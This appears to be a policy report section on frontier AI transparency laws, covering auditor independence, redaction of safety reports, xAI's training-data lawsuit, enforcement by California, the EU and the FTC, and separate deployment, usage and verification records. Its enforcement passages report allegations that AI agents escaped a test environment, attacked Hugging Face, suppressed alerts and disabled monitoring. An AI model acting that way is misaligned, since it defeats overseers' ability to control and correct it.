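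### Who pays and who is qualified

Illinois's act and SB 813 both let the audited company pay its auditor, and both forbid tying the fee to the result. This stops a company from paying more for a favorable report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. If an audit firm had four clients that each paid $3 million a year, losing one over a harsh report would cut its income by a quarter. The client could then look for a more lenient auditor, because Illinois lets the developer choose.

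The problem is worse in AI auditing than in financial auditing because there are so few developers. Losing one client would hurt an AI auditor more than it would hurt a large accounting firm with thousands of clients.

Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. These measures would help, but the developer would still choose its auditor. A stronger solution would be for a regulator to appoint the auditors and pay them from a common fund that developers pay into.

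Qualified people are also scarce. Accounting firms know how to trace a decision through a company's records, but may have nobody who can test how well a model hacks at its best. Specialist testers often have the opposite problem. Illinois accepts auditors who contract with technical experts, so the two could work together. Many of those experts have recently worked for developers, so California's 12-month rule will leave even fewer available. The rule still seems worth having, since engineers should not audit tests they recently designed.

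All existing large developers will need an auditor from the same date in 2028. If only three or four teams can do the work, some companies will get a rushed audit or wait a long time for a good one. Illinois could reduce the pressure on auditors by letting companies start at different times during the year.

### Testing without the developer's help

Outsiders can test a developer's public products without being hired by it, but only within the terms of service. These terms can forbid customers from publishing benchmark results, reverse-engineering a model or trying to get around its safeguards. Some of these limits have good reasons. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary API access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or break its safeguards.

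But the same terms can block honest research. To check a company's published refusal rate, a researcher has to send thousands of requests that the model should refuse. The company's monitoring software will likely flag these requests as abuse, and she could lose her account before finishing the study. A ban on publishing benchmarks is harder to defend because it also covers harmless comparisons and leaves the company as the main source of scores for its own models.

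Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith research and auditing that follow established best practices. Developers could offer similar protections by contract without waiting for a law. Researchers would register an account and report dangerous findings privately first, and in return they would keep their access and their right to publish. They would see only the product's answers, so they couldn't replace auditors with access to logs and staff. But they could start the day a model was released, and the company wouldn't control which questions they asked.

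## Trade secrets, security and other limits on disclosure

Auditors can read material that the public never sees. In the US, the developer makes the first decision about what to withhold, and the law only loosely limits that choice.

### What developers may remove

Under California law, developers may redact their published documents only where this is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

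Much of a large developer's transparency report consists of summaries, and a developer can leave a detail out of a summary without having to mark or explain a redaction. The redaction rule therefore matters most for the safety framework, which the developer must publish as a whole. The act also gives no state office an express right to ask for the unredacted text, so the attorney general would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to see it.

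When the state receives incident reports, assessments of internal use or reports from employees, a separate exemption protects them from public-records requests. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such exemptions, and they said that publishing these documents could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold some passages for a while, but the exemption covers entire documents and has no end date.

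Illinois allows redactions on the same grounds as California and also requires developers to describe and justify them, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A company must keep its unredacted audit reports until five years after it stops deploying frontier models, so a company that always has one deployed can never delete them. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. Officials may have to judge the company from a copy it has edited. The Illinois, California and New York laws are very similar apart from the audits, so a redaction that is justified in California should usually be justified in New York too.

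In the EU, regulators receive much more detail than the public. Signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office an almost unredacted Model Report, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets and source code. According to the Act's recitals, the public summary of training data should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. A signatory that has to publish a short version of its Model Report can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

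The EU's approach seems better for judging a particular model, because at least one outside body can read the whole argument. California's approach makes more information public by default, but possibly nobody outside the company has the full text.

### Business reasons for secrecy

Developers worry most that disclosure will help competitors. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has argued that disclosing training data would show competitors how to reverse-engineer its models, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*. How convincing this argument is depends on how detailed the disclosure is. Suppose a company tries 40 mixtures of computer code and ordinary text before finding the one that trains the best model. Disclosing the proportions of that mixture would let a competitor skip the search, but disclosing only that the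 model was trained on code and text would not.

Plans for future models are sensitive because competitors who learn a company's strategy may speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues gave the same warning about internal models.

Contracts with the federal government can also limit disclosure. California's act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon bought a model on terms that kept its test results secret, the developer might not have to publish those results under the act. The act makes no such exception for private customers, so a developer that promises secrecy to a bank still has to publish what the law requires.

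Users have an interest in secrecy too, because reports on misuse draw on their private conversations.

The reasons for redacting information last for different lengths of time. A launch date stops being secret on launch day, and a training method loses value as competitors find better ones, but a patient's medical history stays private. The state laws do not require developers to restore a redacted passage once the reason for removing it has passed. Developers could put a review date beside each redaction and restore passages voluntarily.

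### Publishing a finding without the method

Publishing some test results would help attackers. Wording that gets past one company's filter may also work on other companies' models. A list of the requests that a filter tends to miss shows attackers where to start. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before the maker has fixed it puts everyone who runs that software at risk.

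Scores are usually much safer to publish than methods, though they can still help an attacker a little. For example, if a company reports that its model is excellent at one laboratory step and poor at the next, a would-be poisoner learns which step needs a human expert. But attackers can often learn this by trying the product, while most customers and officials have no other practical way to find out.

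A developer can report a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it. An invented example:

> Our filter blocked 97 of 100 requests for help with chemical weapons. A rewording technique reduced that number to 40. We repaired the filter on 20 February, and it then blocked 95 of 100 reworded requests. We removed two sentences describing the technique because it may work on other companies' models. Our auditor has the full text.

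Readers learn how bad the weakness was, whether the repair worked, what was withheld and who has seen it. If the company had written only that it "removed some details for security reasons", readers would not know that the filter had ever failed.

California's act defines catastrophic risk to exclude risks from information that is already public in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The act does not apply this test to redactions, but it is also useful for deciding what to redact, because a company has a weak case for removing a technique that anyone can find in a textbook.

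A developer also has less reason to keep an attack technique secret once it has fixed the flaw, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can't fix the copies people have downloaded, so it may have to withhold the technique indefinitely.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

A court case over California's training-data law, AB 2013, is testing how far trade secrets and free speech limit what a state can make developers publish. The law requires a high-level summary covering 12 topics, such as the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. It exempts certain security, aviation and defense systems but, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

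xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argued that its data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It maintained that full compliance would require more.

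On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes how he dealt with xAI's three arguments.

xAI first argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation. Bernal accepted that data sets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. The company had not claimed that its data sets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company in this position does have to describe its secret to prove that it has one, but it can ask the court to keep that evidence sealed.

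xAI also argued that the law is too vague, partly because it does not define "dataset". Bernal was unconvinced, noting that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint with apparent ease.

xAI's free speech argument came closest to succeeding. A law that makes a company speak directly to the public generally has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that these summaries probably are commercial speech because they help people choose between products. California therefore has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The court had too little evidence to settle the second point. Bernal concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

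xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force, and the proceedings before Bernal are paused. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so it may leave the constitutional questions open.

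On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show competitors what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish, and that telling consumers about a product is "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

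AI researchers and two nonprofit groups filed a brief supporting California's AI transparency law, arguing that undisclosed training data can hide illegal material and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions are also in the training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports disclosure. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly.

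The summaries published so far do little to support either side. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. This gives competitors very little to copy, and researchers can't use it to check for contamination. It is unclear how much more detail California could demand.

The Ninth Circuit may treat some items in the law differently from others. In a climate reporting case, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

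The outcome could also affect transparency reports. The languages a model supports and its intended uses are clearly facts about a product. A summary of catastrophic risk is harder to call commercial speech, because it also informs people who will never buy the model. A developer could challenge SB 53 on this ground, though the right to redact trade secrets would weaken any claim that the state had taken its property. Bernal's order also distinguishes laws that make companies address the public from laws that make them report to the government. If courts restrict the public reports, states could probably still require confidential ones.

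### Who decides what reviewers can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported.

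In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

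Two sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) said that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. One of the sources added, however, that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

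The sources are anonymous and the talks were still changing, so this is weak evidence about the final contracts. But the companies' own replies show a difference between a right only to remove secrets, which leaves the evaluator's conclusion in place, and a right to approve the report. A company with approval rights can delay the report until the evaluator softens the conclusion, and readers would never know. Anthropic's approval right is therefore the more worrying one. It applies only to new firms, but they are likely to be the most anxious to be hired again.

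Redacting trade secrets can still make an evaluation much less useful to readers. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a new training method might make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. If the method is a trade secret that the evaluator can't mention, the evaluator can't explain why the company's monitoring may fail.

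A fair contract would give the company a short, fixed period, perhaps ten business days, to request specific cuts to the evaluator's report. The evaluator would mark every cut, and an independent person with access to the full text would settle disputes. The company would have no power over the conclusions or the publication date.

The proposed limit on auditors working for two companies should also specify whether it covers firms or individuals. If it covered firms, the six companies that must hire auditors under the White House Accord would need six different firms, and there may not be that many good ones. A limit on individuals would let one firm audit several companies with separate teams.

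### Sorting ten items

The developer in the running example has written a full internal report on its model and must decide who should see each part. The table sorts ten items by what each reader needs and what disclosure could damage. It is a suggestion for good practice, not a statement of what any one law requires.

| Item in the report | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke into a test network in 36 of 200 attempts; the company's limit is 10% | Public | Shows the danger and the broken limit without explaining how to attack |
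| Outside evaluators had nine days and never tested the model without its filters | Public | Readers need this to judge the findings; embarrassment is no reason to hide it |
| The training data included web pages, licensed books and users' conversations | Public | Broad categories help customers and tell competitors little |
| The type of biological request that the filter misses most often | Regulator only, until repaired | Officials can judge how urgent the problem is; attackers would start there |
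| The next model is due in September | Regulator only, until announced | Officials can prepare; competitors could change their own plans |
| Two of the five members of the release committee voted to delay | Regulator only | Shows that the decision was close; publishing votes could discourage dissent |
| The commands the model used to break in | Auditor only | Needed to check the score; could serve as instructions for an attack |
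| The exact mixture of training data and the rules for filtering it | Auditor only | Needed to check for contamination; competitors could copy it |
| Details of an unrepaired flaw that the model found in another company's software | Withheld | Only the software's maker needs the details; the report can mention that the flaw exists |
| The name and medical history of a user whose complaint led to a new test | Withheld | Nobody needs them to check the test |

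The committee vote is the most debatable item. The public has a strong interest in knowing that two of the people responsible for safety wanted to wait. But if members expect to see their votes in the news, they may stop voting against launches. The company should publish the vote if it has publicly called the decision unanimous, because keeping it secret would leave a false statement uncorrected.

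This arrangement would not fit California well. The state has confidential channels for reports on incidents and internal use, but none for the rest of a release report. No state official would see the three regulator-only items unless they came up in an incident or internal-use report.

In the EU, the AI Office would receive more than the table shows, because the Model Report also covers the training method and data. Some of the report's random samples of inputs and outputs could contain the break-in commands, and the signatory could not remove them by claiming they are trade secrets. Developers therefore depend heavily on the AI Office's security to protect this information.

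### Whether outsiders can detect over-redaction

When a developer marks a redaction and gives a reason, readers can't see whether the reason is true, but they can look for clues in other documents. If one company removes the number of questions in a virology test as a security risk while its competitors publish theirs without harm, the redaction was probably unnecessary. Readers can also compare versions that the company has published in different places or at different times.

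Sometimes a disclosure is so thin that outsiders can tell something is missing. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material for its AI. A federal judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge was expressing doubt, not making a finding, and the dispute was about evidence in a lawsuit, not redactions in a safety report. The plaintiffs also had a reason to look closely, and anyone could judge whether the disclosure was plausible. Outsiders would have no similar way to tell if a company left out one of its internal hacking tests.

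Reliable detection requires someone who can read both versions. That person need not check every redaction. Suppose a report has 60 redactions, 12 of them unjustified, and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad redaction is

1 − (48/60 × 47/59 × … × 39/51) ≈ 0.91,

or about 91%. If only three of the 60 were unjustified, the chance would fall to about 43%. A random sample can therefore expose a company that redacts too much as a habit, but it could easily miss the single cut that matters most. The reviewer should also read every redaction that affects a conclusion about risk.

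Illinois's auditors will be well placed to check redactions from 2028, because they will see the unredacted documents. But the developer can redact the audit report before publishing it. An auditor who finds that a developer has hidden a failed test may therefore have to describe the problem in general terms, such as "two redactions in the cyber chapter were not necessary", so that the developer has no good reason to remove the sentence.

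When a developer publishes a redacted report, it could also publish a hash of the full text combined with a secret random value, and keep that value with the text. If a dispute arose years later, a court could obtain both and check that the developer had not changed the text since publication. The hash wouldn't show whether a redaction was justified, but it would make the duty to keep the original much easier to enforce.

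Details omitted from a developer's summary are harder to detect than redactions because they leave no mark. A state could give developers a fixed list of items, such as the number of attempts in each test and the model version tested, and require them to mark each one as published, removed or not done. To keep an item secret, a developer would then have to mark it as removed and give a reason.

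## Enforcement and the record of compliance

A developer that leaves a failed test out of its report risks a penalty only if an authority finds out and has the power to act. By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty under California's SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the suit relies on older laws.

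### Penalties and who can impose them

| Regime | Who can act | Maximum fine | What the authorities receive without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Incident reports, summaries on internal use, reports from employees |
| New York, from 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Incident reports, summaries on internal use, disclosure statements |
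| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney General | Same as New York | Same as New York, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 |
| EU | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model Reports and incident reports from signatories of the Code |

In California, fines depend on the severity of the violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement that the act prohibits, or breaking its own safety framework. The law firm ZwillGen says the penalty applies to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but the state probably could not fine them under the act for failing to do so.

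The good-faith exception is narrow. In the audit example, the engineers honestly believed the company had followed its framework, but a court might find it unreasonable to assume that nine more days of training could not affect a model's hacking ability. The exception also covers only statements, so an honest mistake is no defense to launching without the approval the framework required, though it might reduce the fine.

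These fines are small for the companies they are meant to deter. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The total could be higher if a court counted each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, but the act does not specify how to count violations.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services collects the reports and can make rules, while the attorney general's new unit takes developers to court. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue, and Latham & Watkins notes that the act gives private citizens no right to do so. From 2028, annual audit reports should make the Illinois attorney general's job the easiest of the three, though redactions could still hide the most useful details.

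The EU has much stronger powers, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Suppose the AI Office suspects that the developer in the running example left an alarming hacking result out of its Model Report. It would start by requesting the documents, stating its purpose and a deadline. If the documents did not settle the matter, the Commission could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and could demand access to the model through its API or to its source code. It could then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

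The Commission can fine a developer for violating the Act, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring an order. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Developers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

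### Disputed and late reports

Complaints about late reports predate the laws. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company was legally required to publish a report at the time. Under California's act, the requirement would depend on who can use the model and how much computing went into it, rather than on how the company labels it.

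The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the act took effect. The dispute concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place.

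OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. OpenAI had judged from indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

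Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it has not announced a case over the model since.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but it hurt itself by waiting to explain it. It could easily have amended the sentence before the launch and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing", since the act lets companies write their own plans. The case also exposes a gap in the law, which lets the company that writes a promise interpret it first. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Applying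 the same rule to safety frameworks would give developers a good reason to write clearly.

The same two critics raised a more serious question after the Hugging Face break-in. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework, and Johnston agreed. At that level, the company must have certain safeguards before it continues development. If the critics are right, continuing to develop the model without those safeguards could have violated SB 53. OpenAI has responded to general criticism of the incident by saying that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

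### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which compels a company to hand over information. His office also said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

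The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment, and that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested these claims.

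OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California's suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI's steps since then include publishing technical and independent reports and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

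The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. One good reason to leave out SB 53 is that most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires an injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Another is that its penalty clause provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair-competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes.

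Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone writes that Bonta cited the company's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research, published a month later, on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Public reports are meant to support this kind of enforcement, and the state would have had a weaker case without them. But lawyers at other laboratories will have noticed, and some will advise their companies to publish less. States could reduce this problem by promising lower penalties to developers that promptly report their own failures.

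### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and has no special power over AI safety reports. On 14 October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as part of an inquiry begun that summer. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

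The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might build a case. The agency can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers. If a company advertised a model as carefully contained while its incident files described repeated escapes, the agency could argue that the advertising was deceptive. A false claim in a system card might also count as deceptive if customers relied on it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

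OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On the day of the demands, eight states also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and told them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) writes that the demand appears to confirm Anthropic's earlier warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. That is hard to judge,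 because the FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and demanded testimony from people at other companies. The FTC has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. Congress has passed no law requiring such reports, so a company that ignored the instruction might face pressure from several agencies but no obvious fine.

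### Assessments of the first year

Two think tanks that reviewed the state laws in late 2026 broadly support starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way to avoid the risk of entrenching bad policy by regulating too early without leaving people exposed by regulating too late. The law has companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which should help legislators write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

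Bailey values transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments, so a good test of the law is whether companies keep them. In the first year there were accusations of broken commitments but no rulings. Ziosi and colleagues care more about whether governments learn enough to act well. They conclude that California still needs better capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also consider the level of detail in safety frameworks an open question, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests it is urgent.

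The Carnegie group knows the law well but is not a detached observer. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

Carnegie's description of the approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" is too generous to SB 53 as it stands. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued before the law took effect that it offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year mostly matches that prediction. A watchdog group raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint after reading public documents, and California began its formal investigation of OpenAI well after the company itself had announced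 the break-in. The subpoena shows that the state can obtain evidence once it has a reason to look, but that reason had to come from someone outside the state government.

California's first official figures on incidents and on disclosures by employees are due from 1 January 2027. A total of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition was too narrow, or that companies failed to report.

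On 18 November, without waiting for these figures, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a state power to shut AI down in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). These measures would extend a disclosure law to restrict what developers may do.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

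The federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 was part of that opposition. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress can override it or a court strike it down. So far, the state duties remain in place.

The main proposal in Congress to broadly override state AI laws is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. For three years after passage, it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. Obernolte and Trahan did introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would also displace much of what the states have enacted.

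The draft would replace many state duties with federal ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations. Companies would publish a safety framework and report on their testing, but would not need the government's approval to release a model, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Most of the familiar documents would therefore survive in some form, but federal officials would be in charge of them. State attorneys general could lose the power to enforce the specialized AI laws, which would matter if a future administration had little interest in enforcing them.

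The states have already provided a less drastic way to avoid duplication. All three laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In Illinois, the state emergency agency decides which federal standards qualify. If Congress later weakened its standard, the state duty would remain.

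Supporters of an override argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". For these laws, the cost looks modest so far. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only small adjustments for most of Illinois's rules, with the annual audit as the main exception. Newsom's proposals would strengthen Londono's argument, because a developer could face a shutdown power in one state but not in the others.

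Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts some federal override of state rules, but only in exchange for a strong federal system. Its paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, would limit the override to the specific functions that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. This seems the better approach, since a state rule would disappear only where a federal one had replaced it.

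If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would still owe the EU its documents, and the six companies that signed the White House Accord would still have promises to keep, though they would face no penalties for breaking them. Laws that apply to every kind of business would probably survive too, including the unfair competition and nuisance statutes that California relies on in its case against OpenAI. The American public would lose more, because system cards would again be largely voluntary, as they were when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one.

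## Keeping deployment, usage and verification updates separate

Whichever government ends up enforcing them, these duties leave a large developer with many documents to keep consistent. One model can require a public report at release, a longer confidential one for the AI Office, incident reports on several deadlines and, in Illinois, an audit. A developer could manage this by keeping three running records and drawing each legal document from them:

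- The deployment record covers which version of the model the developer is serving, to whom, with which safeguards, and what has changed.
- The usage record covers how people use the model, how some of them misuse it, and any incidents.
- The verification record covers which claims someone has checked, who checked them, on which version, with what access and with what result.

No law requires this design, and it doesn't replace any existing duties. For example, developers must still publish California's transparency report as a complete document by the day of deployment. Most of the report would come from the deployment record, and its summary of outside evaluators' involvement from the verification record.

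The developer's own test results count as claims, so they go in the release report. When someone other than the author checks one of these results, that check starts an entry in the verification record.

### How the records differ

| | Deployment | Usage | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Release engineers and safety staff | Investigators and data analysts | The person who did the check |
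| Timing | At every change | Totals at fixed intervals; incidents within days | When a check ends |
| Main readers | Customers, auditors, regulators | Regulators, other developers, researchers | Anyone relying on a claim |
| Usually confidential | Weak points in filters; future plans | Conversations, victims' names, detection methods | Attack methods; trade secrets the checker saw |

Release engineers know exactly when a filter changed, but they have no reason to read customers' conversations. Investigators read some of those conversations, and may need months to see that dozens of accounts belong to one group. If both teams wrote a single report, either news of the filter change would wait for the investigation or the investigators would publish before they understood the case.

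Verification needs its own record, mainly so that the developer can't reword an auditor's finding in the next edition of its report. The auditor should write the entry, and the developer should only link to it.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, calls for short tests after each phase of later training, before new teams get access to a model, and before the model gets new tools. Each of these events changes what someone can do with the model, so each deserves a dated entry in the deployment record, even if the model's name on the website stays the same.

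### How far law and practice already separate them

| | Deployment | Usage | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency report, public | Incident reports and summaries on internal use, confidential | No separate document |
| New York, from 2027 | Same | Same, with a shorter incident deadline | No separate document |
| Illinois | Same, from 2027 | Same as New York, from 2027 | Annual audit from 2028, published with redactions |
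| EU Code | Model Report, with a changelog for updates | Incident reports to the AI Office | Outside evaluators' reports, inside the Model Report |
| Anthropic | System cards | Threat reports and account-ban totals | Some outside reviews, published by the reviewer |
| OpenAI | System cards | Threat reports | Some outside test reports |
| Google DeepMind | Model cards | One threat report by late 2025 | Let METR examine internal models in 2026 |

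The laws keep deployment reports fairly separate from incident reports, because the two have different deadlines and recipients. Only the Illinois law provides for a separate verification document. The state laws don't cover ordinary usage, so that part of the usage record would be voluntary.

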